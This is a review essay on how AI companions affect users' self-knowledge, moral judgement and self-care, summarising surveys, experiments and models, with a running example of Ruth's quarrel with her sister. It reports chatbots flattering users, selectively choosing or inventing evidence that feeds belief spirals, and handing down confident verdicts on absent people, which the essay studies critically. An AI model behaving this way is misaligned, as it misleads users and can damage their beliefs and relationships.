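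Giubilini and colleagues also hope that a personalised model would help people decide what kind of person to become. Future You, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does something similar in a single session. It asks young adults about their goals and qualities, then lets them chat with a simulated version of themselves at 60 that has invented memories of the intervening years. In a study of 344 people, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that users felt less anxious afterwards and more connected to their future selves. That connection may encourage people to save money or look after their health. But the model made up the life it described, so users could learn about themselves only from their own reactions. Someone who felt disappointed to hear about a long career in law, for example, might have learned something important about what they wanted.

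### Who does the interpreting

A personalised model could also cause problems by predicting people too well. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue that a person's interests and identity form through dealings with other people, places and tools, and that there is no fixed self with ready-made preferences to discover. They argue that generative AI increasingly anticipates, or "intercepts", what people would otherwise have started themselves. They apply this argument to what people make, the everyday settings in which people act and, with companion chatbots in mind, how people relate to themselves.

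Ruth's case shows how interception might work. After a call with her sister, she feels bad but doesn't yet know whether she is angry, guilty or just tired. Her companion, which has the old note about her sister, suggests that she feels disrespected again. This is plausible, so she accepts it, becomes angry and sends a sharp message. If she had been left alone for ten minutes, she might have realised that she felt guilty about forgetting her sister's birthday. Afterwards, Ruth and the companion will both treat the guess as correct because she became angry, even though the guess helped cause that anger.

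Friends also tell us what we feel, and sometimes they are wrong. Schiller and colleagues discuss a similar objection about AI assistants, that human assistants have always acted on other people's behalf. They answer that a human assistant has a position and a life of their own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. They also discuss a definition of a good assistant as one that avoids surprising the person it acts for. That rule seems sensible for booking a restaurant but is a bad one for self-knowledge, since people often learn most about themselves from things they did not expect to hear.

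Schiller and colleagues present their argument as a framework for asking questions and don't claim to have measured these effects. They also recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who warns that writing will make people rely on it to remember. Hardly anyone now sees writing as a threat to the self, and diaries are a common aid to self-reflection. A tool can take over part of a mental task and still leave people better at the rest.

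Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reflective Agency* that too much automation in reflection tools can erode users' agency, meaning their ability to interpret their own experiences independently. They examined six apps, including Replika and the journaling app Mindsera, and surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of them. Mindsera automatically summarises a user's mental state after an entry, for example as 25% stress and 75% frustration. Kim and colleagues worry that users who read this summary straight away will accept it before thinking about what they wrote.

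The survey respondents shared some of this concern. Sixteen of the 20 wanted to initiate reflection themselves, always or mostly. Thirteen disagreed that a journal entry would still reflect their thoughts if an AI had rephrased it. But all 20 found it moderately or very helpful when AI expanded on an entry with prompts or interpretations, and 15 said the same about summaries and tags. One respondent said they would rely heavily on AI to make sense of their experiences.

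This is evidence of what people want from a journaling tool, but the survey was too small to show how common these wishes are. Kim and colleagues did not measure people's ability to interpret their experiences before and after using an app, so they haven't shown that automation erodes that ability. Researchers could test this by asking people to explain their own reactions to events without AI help, once before they start using automatic summaries and again a few months later.

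In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote about gratitude with either an AI co-writing tool that suggested wording or one that gave only prompts. The co-writing group found their tool easier to use, but the prompts group felt more strongly that the writing was human work. Within the co-writing group, people who accepted more suggestions felt less control and ownership. The suggestions may not be the cause, because people who were less interested in the exercise might both accept more suggestions and care less about the result.

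In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people wrote about their own experiences and then read an AI's more positive versions. Several felt that they were meeting another self. One person found it "like seeing a very positive version of myself", and another felt that an inspired self was giving her feedback. When the rewriting didn't fit, it felt intrusive, and one participant asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Objecting like this can be useful, because you have to notice what the AI got wrong, and you may then describe the experience more exactly than you did the first time. A version that is slightly wrong but pleasant to believe is more dangerous, because you are less likely to question it.

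Some designers try to leave the interpretation to the user. *Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype companion for reflecting on sleep and step counts. In the morning, the user picks a realistic range for the day, called a comfort zone. In the evening, KRIYA compares the result with that range, gives a "surprise score" and offers possible reasons for any difference, such as the weather or a busy schedule. The researchers wanted users to wonder why something had happened rather than whether they had failed.

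Zhu and colleagues interviewed 18 college students for an hour each as they tried the prototype. The students gave it a median usability score of 76 out of 100, and described moments when curiosity replaced self-criticism. Whether they found the reflection supportive or stressful depended partly on its emotional tone. To protect their privacy, the students used made-up data, so none of them could learn about their own sleep. The surprise score may be the most promising part, because it compares what people expect of themselves with what they do. If researchers tested KRIYA with users' real data for several months, they could see whether the surprises became smaller, and whether this was because users knew themselves better or because they chose wider ranges.

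Nepal and colleagues' study of a career chatbot suggests that a chatbot can avoid doing users' thinking for them. They found only two messages in which the chatbot gave long, unrequested advice. Participants also rarely borrowed its words, and only two of their 6,491 messages shared more than a fifth of their wording with the chatbot's previous message. The chatbot did restate or summarise what participants had said in 84% of its messages, and a summary can shift someone's view even if they don't repeat its wording. Even so, participants did most of the thinking themselves. This chatbot was instructed to ask questions, though, and a companion instructed to soothe people might leave them much less thinking to do.

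### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, is a much larger study. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. They were active, paying customers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Anthropic combined their answers with interviews conducted by an AI and records of how they used Claude. It measured life satisfaction, sense of competence, relationships and self-knowledge. Anthropic makes the product it studied, although several of its findings are unflattering.

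The self-knowledge questions measured only people's own opinions of how well they understood their thinking. In March, 83% said they clearly knew what they thought and believed about things that mattered to them, 90% said they knew why they held their views, and 74% said they relied on their own judgement when making decisions. These figures come from *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (袁, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the 47-page report.

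How much people used Claude had almost no connection with any of the four measures, whether use was measured by time spent, days active, number of conversations or how long someone had been a user. The heaviest users didn't report clearly lower wellbeing, although there were few of them. Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, which might partly reflect higher incomes.

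Intentionality, Anthropic's term for using AI deliberately and feeling in control of it, was a better predictor. Most people described their use as a considered choice (86%) and said they could control how much they used it (76%), but 38% sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. People who used AI more deliberately tended to score higher on all four measures: self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36), relationships (0.29), competence (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

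A correlation of 0.36 is moderate, and means that differences in deliberate use account for roughly 13% of the variation in self-knowledge scores. If you picked two users at random and guessed that the more deliberate one had the higher self-knowledge score, you would be right about 62% of the time, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For life satisfaction, you would be right about 55% of the time. The link is too weak to predict much about any one person, but in a sample of more than two thousand it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

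The link between deliberate AI use and self-knowledge doesn't show that using AI deliberately gives people self-knowledge. Anthropic suggests that self-knowledge may instead lead to deliberate use, because someone who knows what they want can more easily decide when to use AI. Age might also contribute to the link. The average score for deliberate use rose from 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 to 4.50 among those 65 and over, and older people may know themselves better because they have had longer to learn.

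The two measures also overlap in meaning. A person who says they rely on their own judgement when making decisions is likely to say that using AI is a choice they have thought about, since both answers describe someone who thinks before acting. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the others weakened. The adjustment can't remove the overlap, however, or show whether people's answers are accurate.

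Even if deliberate use improved self-knowledge, the study wouldn't show that conversation was responsible. A programmer who opens Claude only to fix bugs and never mentions her feelings could get a top score for deliberate use, while someone who confides in a companion every night because they can't stop would get a low one. To learn whether confiding helps, researchers would need to compare people who discuss their lives with Claude to similar people who don't.

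A six-month follow-up gives limited evidence that users did not come to feel they knew themselves better. Their answers to the three self-knowledge questions did not change significantly between March and September. But they were already using Claude in March, so any early change would have happened before the first survey. Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude.

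Of the four measures, only the sense of competence fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The fall was three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall, and many young people start a new course or job in September. In a separate set of 535 interviews, 80% of people said they had improved or gained at least one skill, and 15% said a skill had deteriorated. According to 凤凰网, independent thinking came second among the skills people felt they were losing, after writing code line by line.

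That complaint is close to what Schiller and colleagues fear, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. People may have noticed a real decline in their independent thinking, or they may now compare themselves with a tool that answers in seconds. Agreement that using AI was a considered and controllable choice also fell over the six months, though the overall score for deliberate use did not change significantly.

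The interviews offer limited support for Leuenberger's concern about human relationships. Of 578 people who discussed the subject, 48% said AI had not changed their relationships, and 10% used it to work through emotions or understand other people. But 7% had begun asking AI for help instead of asking another person, 4% had replaced some of their emotional conversations with it, and 5% reported friction or distance. People who stop asking friends for advice also stop hearing what their friends think of them, so this minority could lose some self-knowledge too. The survey scores for relationships did not change significantly.

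Anthropic also counted how often Claude was clearly sycophantic. In spring, it was in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. Women used Claude more for emotional and creative conversations, and adjusting for the type of conversation reduced the gap between the average woman and the average man from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3. By September the rates had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men, which Anthropic thinks may be partly due to its work on reducing sycophancy. Users' opinions of how well they knew themselves stayed about the same. This could mean that most of them hadn't taken the flattery seriously, or that they had believed it and never found out it was wrong.

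## What happens to users' values and moral judgement?

Flattery can affect how people judge right and wrong as well as how they see themselves. Ruth, whose sister came forty minutes late to dinner, believes that relatives should forgive each other and that people should treat each other with respect. Talking to a companion about the quarrel could affect these values in four ways.

Ruth might clarify a value, for instance by realising that she minds unreliability much more than rudeness. She might harden one, becoming certain after a week of sympathetic replies that respect always matters more than forgiveness. The companion might replace one, if it keeps telling her to put her own peace of mind first and she starts to judge her family by that rule. Or she might hand over the judgement, by asking the companion after every quarrel who was in the wrong and accepting its answer. Her values might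 not change in that case, since the companion may give the verdicts she would have reached herself.

Most of the evidence that companions clarify users' values comes from users' own accounts. One man, for example, said his companion sharpened his views on ethics. Experiments mainly measure whether users' views harden.

### Who should apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their actions in the dispute or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved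 of their actions. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how average ratings after endorsement differed from those after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
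| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for one short exchange. In the imagined disputes, people who read disapproval thought on average that they had been somewhat wrong, while those who read endorsement thought they had been somewhat right. In the real conflicts, both groups leaned towards thinking they were right, and endorsement reduced willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disapproval.

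Neither a warm tone nor labelling a reply as AI-written made a significant difference to these judgements, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

The experiments had no neutral group. The disapproving AI may have made people more apologetic than they would have been otherwise. If so, endorsement had less effect than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

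Another weakness of the live chats is that nobody else judged those conflicts. Some participants were probably in the right, so it may have been reasonable for them to feel less need to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but people have less at stake in them. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone later made up with a friend.

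### Stronger political opinions

Political attitudes are closer to values than a verdict on one quarrel is. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on these attitudes with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

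People who talked to the validating chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, while those who talked to the questioning one became less so. Validation also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased, which would have made it hard for them to notice what had influenced them.

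The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of validation from those of facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If the same is true of personal quarrels, a company could remove every compliment from a companion's replies without preventing most of the hardening in users' attitudes. Ruth's companion could still harden her view by repeatedly listing reasons why lateness is disrespectful.

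### A contrary result

In both sets of experiments, the researchers made the AI take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' study. They also tested a standard model with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final choice.

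The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat. The result was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. A more sycophantic version of the AI brought the two sides together less, but didn't leave them significantly further apart than people who had no chat.

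Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI gave people useful information and that people allowed for its bias. Choices moved together more when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them. Their accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Questions of preference had no correct answer against which to check whether participants had clarified what they wanted or had only become surer of it.

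This is good evidence that sycophantic AI does not necessarily make people more extreme, but it is less reassuring about quarrels. An AI has a lot of information about investing that a user may lack, but all its information about Ruth's sister comes from Ruth. The participants also had no long relationship with the AI, which in ordinary use might make them trust it more or teach them how readily it agrees. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than people who used it less, which favours the idea that users learn how readily it agrees.

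The findings on what users like also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies as 9% to 15% better and were more willing to use that AI again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Both results would make sense if people prefer approval to criticism but already get about as much approval as they want.

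### How much an AI's agreement is worth

Ruth is 60% sure she was right to shout at her sister, so her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. She describes the quarrel to her companion, and it agrees that she was right. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the probability that it would agree if she were right, divided by the probability that it would agree if she were wrong.

Ruth assumes that the companion is twice as likely to agree with her if she was right. Each agreement therefore doubles her odds, from 3 to 2 (60%) to 3 to 1 (75%), then 6 to 1 (86%) and 12 to 1 (92%). But if the companion agrees with everybody, it is equally likely to agree whether she was right or wrong. Its agreement shouldn't change her odds, and she should still be 60% sure after a hundred agreements.

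Most companions are probably somewhere in between. For example, a companion might flatter her half the time and judge honestly the other half, when it agrees in 80% of cases where the user is right and 40% where the user is wrong:

P(agrees, if Ruth is right) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

P(agrees, if Ruth is wrong) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Each agreement should then multiply her odds by 0.9/0.7, or 9/7. Three agreements raise her odds to 1.5 × (9/7)³, or about 3.2 to 1, which justifies a confidence of 76% instead of 92%.

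Even 76% is a maximum, because the calculation treats the three agreements as independent. If Ruth tells the same story three times and the companion repeats its first answer, only the first agreement counts, and she should be about 66% sure. Asking a different AI would help less than she might expect, because she would give it the same story with the same omissions.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that people can become surer without getting any closer to the truth. In their model, a person holds each possible explanation *h* with probability *p*(*h*) and tells an AI their current guess. The AI then picks an example *d* to fit that guess. Averaged over the guesses the person might make, each example turns up with exactly the probability *p*(*d*) that they expected. Their average belief after seeing the example is therefore

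Σ *p*(*d*) × [*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] = *p*(*h*),

which is where it started. A crowd of such people would learn nothing overall. But someone who keeps getting examples chosen to fit the same guess will grow more and more certain of it.

In an experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over two further rounds, an AI showed them new sequences that obeyed the rule. When the sequences were random, 29.5% of people found the rule. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chose them, only 5.9% did, about as few as with an AI told to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). The ordinary model also raised people's confidence about as much as the confirming one.

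The model wasn't instructed to flatter, which makes this result more relevant to everyday use. But showing 8-10-12 to someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" isn't quite flattery. People often test their own ideas with examples that fit, and the model may have done the same. Ruth also can't check whether she was right to shout the way a person can check a number rule.

### Belief spirals

So far, Ruth's confidence hasn't affected what she says next. In a real conversation, people who become more confident in a belief are more likely to repeat it, which gives a sycophantic AI more chances to support it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop.

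The simulated user starts out undecided between two answers to a question, only one of which is true. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If it is being impartial, it reports one of them at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

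Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 towards one answer or the other, so she needs only twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one to become over 99% sure of the false one. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. False certainty of this kind was very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it occurred in half the conversations.

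Two precautions helped, but neither protected every user. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, it still misled some users by choosing what to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, and who estimated how often it did so, were misled much less often. Moderate flattery still misled some of them, while very frequent flattery was easier to detect. For these suspicious users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made up false ones, because its bias was harder to spot.

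The user in this model has no other source of information for 100 rounds, whereas Ruth could phone her sister, and one honest conversation might undo a week of flattery. The model also deals with beliefs about facts, not values. It could describe how Ruth becomes convinced that her sister came late on purpose, but evidence about that evening cannot settle whether respect matters more than forgiveness. Still, people's moral judgements depend heavily on what they think happened.

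*Technological folie à deux* describes a simulation of a more realistic conversation, in which a language model played a user who suspected their team had deliberately not invited them to lunch. Another model rated both the user and the chatbot as increasingly paranoid as they talked. This shows the loop can occur in ordinary language, though a model playing a suspicious person may escalate more readily than a real person would.

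### The debate about "AI psychosis"

Some real users have come to believe extraordinary things. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions kept growing. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

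Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether doctors should recognise it as a distinct condition. One reason to do so is that the reported cases look unusual. Most involve delusions, often grandiose, with few hallucinations and little disordered speech. People have long had delusions about technology, but a chatbot can also help build the delusion by adding details and answering doubts. A recognised diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and help researchers count cases consistently.

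However, doctors already have diagnoses that could cover many of these cases, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, and can record chatbot use as a contributing factor. The name also implies that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. Someone who was already becoming ill might have had delusions about whatever they were using at the time. Journalists hear about the most dramatic cases, and there are no good figures on heavy users who come to no harm. Au Yeung and colleagues add that the label may stigmatise people and distract from other problems, such as mania.

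OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't show whether chatbots cause these conditions, because many people in such a large group would have had them anyway. The case for a new diagnosis is weak while the evidence consists mainly of individual reports. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients about chatbots, which they can do without a new diagnosis.

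In some of the reported cases, people gradually handed their decisions and moral reasoning over to the chatbot. They did so willingly, unlike patients with classic delusions of control, who feel that an outside force is directing them. People without delusions can hand over their moral judgement in the same way.

### Asking for a verdict

In the largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, Claude might assure Ruth that her sister came late on purpose (reality distortion), tell her that respect should matter more to her than forgiveness (value judgement distortion), or write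 an angry message that she sends unchanged (action distortion).

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts well.

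One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. For value judgements, the rating depended mostly on how far the user relied on Claude to decide what was right. Regularly asking Claude questions such as "Am I a good person?" counted as moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counted as severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's on the four-step scale, so the model may still have confused moderate and severe cases.

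According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for value judgement distortion, compared with 1 in 1,300 for reality distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. People talk to companions mostly about personal matters, so the overall rates probably understate the risk for companion users.

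In the conversations with potential for value distortion, users asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, sometimes calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom objected. Most often it judged someone in the user's life who had no chance to reply. The potential for reality distortion usually grew during a conversation, as in the models of belief spirals, but the potential for value distortion mostly stayed level. Users seemed to keep asking for verdicts without becoming more extreme.

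Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual harm, and found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In around 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner, an ex or a relative, and many regretted it. The researchers report phrases such as "It wasn't me", although these come from summaries written by a model and are not verbatim. Such regret suggests that people still held their own values, because they could see that the messages didn't fit those values.

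The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in these conversations, but their method was unlikely to detect any, because it depended on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. If Claude had replaced one of Ruth's values, she would judge the result by her new value and might not regret it.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but training a model on these ratings could reward the conversations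 most likely to mislead people.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the replies the model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so ordinary preference training may do little to prevent them.

### When it is reasonable to defer

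Sharma and colleagues believe people must discover their own values. They cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who wanted to restore people's ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it. On this view, an AI that replaces a user's value judgement with its own may disempower the user, even if its judgement is good.

However, nobody works out right and wrong entirely alone. Ruth might sensibly ask an older friend who has settled many family quarrels, and give that friend's opinion more weight than her own. Sharma and colleagues accept this, noting that children rightly defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to defer to others. In their view, deference is harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. But they rate delegation as potential for distortion whether or not it was sensible, so the 1 in 2,100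 figure may include some reasonable requests for advice.

A clear moral verdict can also be what someone needs. If a woman whose partner controls her money and reads her messages asked whether this was abusive, an AI that only invited her to explore her feelings about control would be failing her. Sharma and colleagues say that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis, but many people in her position would not describe their situation as a crisis.

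It makes sense to defer to an adviser who knows the relevant facts and would have answered differently if they had been different. An AI that flatters everyone would give a flattering answer whatever the facts were, and in a quarrel it usually doesn't know them either. It may do better on general questions. For example, if Ruth asked for arguments for and against lending money to relatives, an AI could give her some she had never considered, and she could weigh them herself.

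A harder problem is that some people have bad values. A man might reflect honestly and find that he values revenge. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, an AI that talked him out of it could be distorting his value judgement, while one that helped him plan it could be empowering him. The researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they think a model should not empower harmful aims. This is sensible, but it means they too judge some values by a standard other than whether a person really holds them.

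### Single judgements and lasting values

Hardly any of this research lasted long enough to show whether anyone's values changed. The experiments on quarrels, politics and number puzzles recorded what people thought during or just after a short exchange. Sharma and colleagues examined individual conversations and did not follow users across them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers a longer period. Its five studies, one of which lasted three weeks, involved 3,075 people and examined what happens when people repeatedly discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. The studies are about close relationships, not values, but they suggest an indirect way values might change. If talking to friends and relatives starts to feel like more effort than talking to an AI, people may hear less of the disagreement that could correct a distorted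 judgement.

The month-long study that used the Portrait Values Questionnaire tested whether an AI could predict people's answers, not whether their answers had changed. To find out whether companions change values, researchers could give the questionnaire to new users and a comparison group, and again a year later. But the scores alone wouldn't show whether someone had clarified a value or replaced it. If Ruth rated independence higher and family tradition lower the second time, she might have recognised what she had cared about all along, or absorbed her companion's advice to put herself first.

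## Do companions help users look after themselves?

Advice from a companion can improve a user's health even if it damages a relationship. If a companion keeps telling Ruth to put herself first, she might stop answering her sister's calls, but she might also start going to bed on time and finally see a doctor about her headaches.

In *Studying Self-Care with Generative AI Tools*, Capel, Ploderer and colleagues (2024) asked 24 adults in Australia to use generative AI in their self-care for two weeks and keep a short daily diary. Five of the researchers did the same. The team grouped the ways all 29 people used the tools into five types.

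| Use | People (of 29) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking advice | 22 | A woman who had retired early for medical reasons asked how to answer strangers at a dinner who wanted to know what she did for work |
| Making resources | 12 | A mother generated a bedtime meditation story to suit her four-year-old's sense of humour |
| Self-expression | 9 | A man with a history of poor mental health made images of his mood in the styles of painters he liked |
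| Mentoring | 5 | A researcher used ChatGPT as a triathlon coach |
| Social simulation | 1 | A student generated stories about himself and other characters, changing details to see how an encounter might go |

The counts are a poor guide to how common these uses are outside the study, because the researchers suggested several of the uses in an opening workshop and recruited people who already practised self-care regularly. Nearly all participants used a general assistant or an image generator, and only one used Replika.

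### How a companion could help

A daily check-in can help users notice that they are neglecting themselves. Someone who reports each evening whether they ate lunch and went outside may realise by Thursday that they have done neither all week. People do return to tools of this kind. Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, in *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion*, studied 393,969 users of Ebb, the meditation company Headspace's chatbot for reflection and emotional support. After an update that included a fuller memory, the share of users who had two sessions within seven days rose from 28.5% to 50.8%. But the researchers work for Headspace, and they measured use and ratings, not whether users slept better or worried less. More frequent use may reflect a good habit or dependence on the app.

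Naming a feeling can help someone choose the right remedy. *Words are not enough* (Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues, 2026) explains that talking about emotions can help people notice what they feel, reinterpret a situation and see it from someone else's side. The researchers discussed this with 17 carers and mental health professionals. Carers are an important case because many feel guilty about taking time for themselves. A man looking after his mother might tell a chatbot that he is angry with her and realise after a few questions that he is mainly exhausted, which a night off could relieve. The participants valued text chat for emotional support but worried about relying on it too much and about it making existing problems worse.

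A third way companions might help is by letting users rehearse difficult conversations. The woman who dreaded the dinner felt less torn about going after Microsoft's Copilot suggested replies that sounded natural to her. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), 22 people built their own chatbots and used them for a week, and some made characters that let them confront a source of stress. However, the value of the practice depends on how realistic the character is. A daughter who rehearses telling her father that she won't be home for Christmas will be badly prepared if the chatbot's father takes it well and her own doesn't.

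A conversation may also lead someone to seek treatment. The researcher with the triathlon plan found that she couldn't get up early to train and had little motivation, which was unusual for her. She had an autoimmune condition that can cause fatigue, so she had it checked. She realised something was wrong because she was falling short of the plan, not because ChatGPT had diagnosed anything. Another participant, who had been ill for two years without a diagnosis, gave ChatGPT all her symptoms and looked up each condition it suggested. Based on what she found, she decided to see a specialist in rare diseases and listed what doctors had not yet tested for.

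The same woman's other uses of AI show that it can support self-care without adding to self-knowledge. When worries about a friend kept her awake, ChatGPT told her that nothing was wrong. This may have been what she needed to get to sleep, although ChatGPT had heard only her side. She also had an AI write a guided meditation from her own notes. At first she found it distracting because she recognised her own words. When she listened again later, she had forgotten writing them and felt that "it's like it knows me". A meditation can calm someone without telling them anything new, so mirroring does less harm here than in advice about a quarrel.

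### Looking after a chatbot

People often find it easier to comfort a friend who has failed an exam than to forgive themselves for failing one. Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) tested whether caring for a chatbot could teach people to be kinder to themselves in *Caring for Vincent*. They measured self-compassion, which means being understanding about one's own failings, keeping painful feelings in proportion, and remembering that other people fail and suffer too.

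For two weeks, 67 people, mostly students, exchanged messages with a chatbot called Vincent, for under three minutes a day on average. One version of Vincent led users through self-compassion exercises. The other described its own problems, such as arriving late at an IP address, failing a programming course and forgetting to pay for its server. It then said that it was running out of money and had just had its third job rejection. Users told it that everyone makes mistakes, or gave it practical tips.

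Among people who looked after Vincent, average self-compassion rose from 3.14 to 3.26 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase. The rise from 3.14 to 3.18 among those who did the exercises was not significant. *How chatbots could train our mental condition*, an article from Lee's university, TU/e, concludes that only the needy Vincent, not the caring one, had a positive effect.

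The experiment doesn't support that contrast. One rise can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are too close to tell apart. Lee and colleagues compared the rises directly and found a difference of less than a tenth of a point. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 45% of the time. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so even the significant rise might have occurred because participants happened to have a good two weeks.

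People who started with low self-compassion improved most. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average when researchers measure them again. Lee and colleagues doubt this, writing that people who started with high self-compassion did not decline. But their test result for this group has the opposite sign to the others, which means the group's average fell slightly, as regression to the mean would predict.

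In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 295 people either to help an AI agent or not. Helpers answered questions about a messaging app that the agent was supposedly developing. Helping reduced loneliness, more so when the agent explained why the answers mattered or left people free to refuse. Helpers didn't need a bond with the agent to benefit, and their mood improved more if they had not first chatted with it about music and films.

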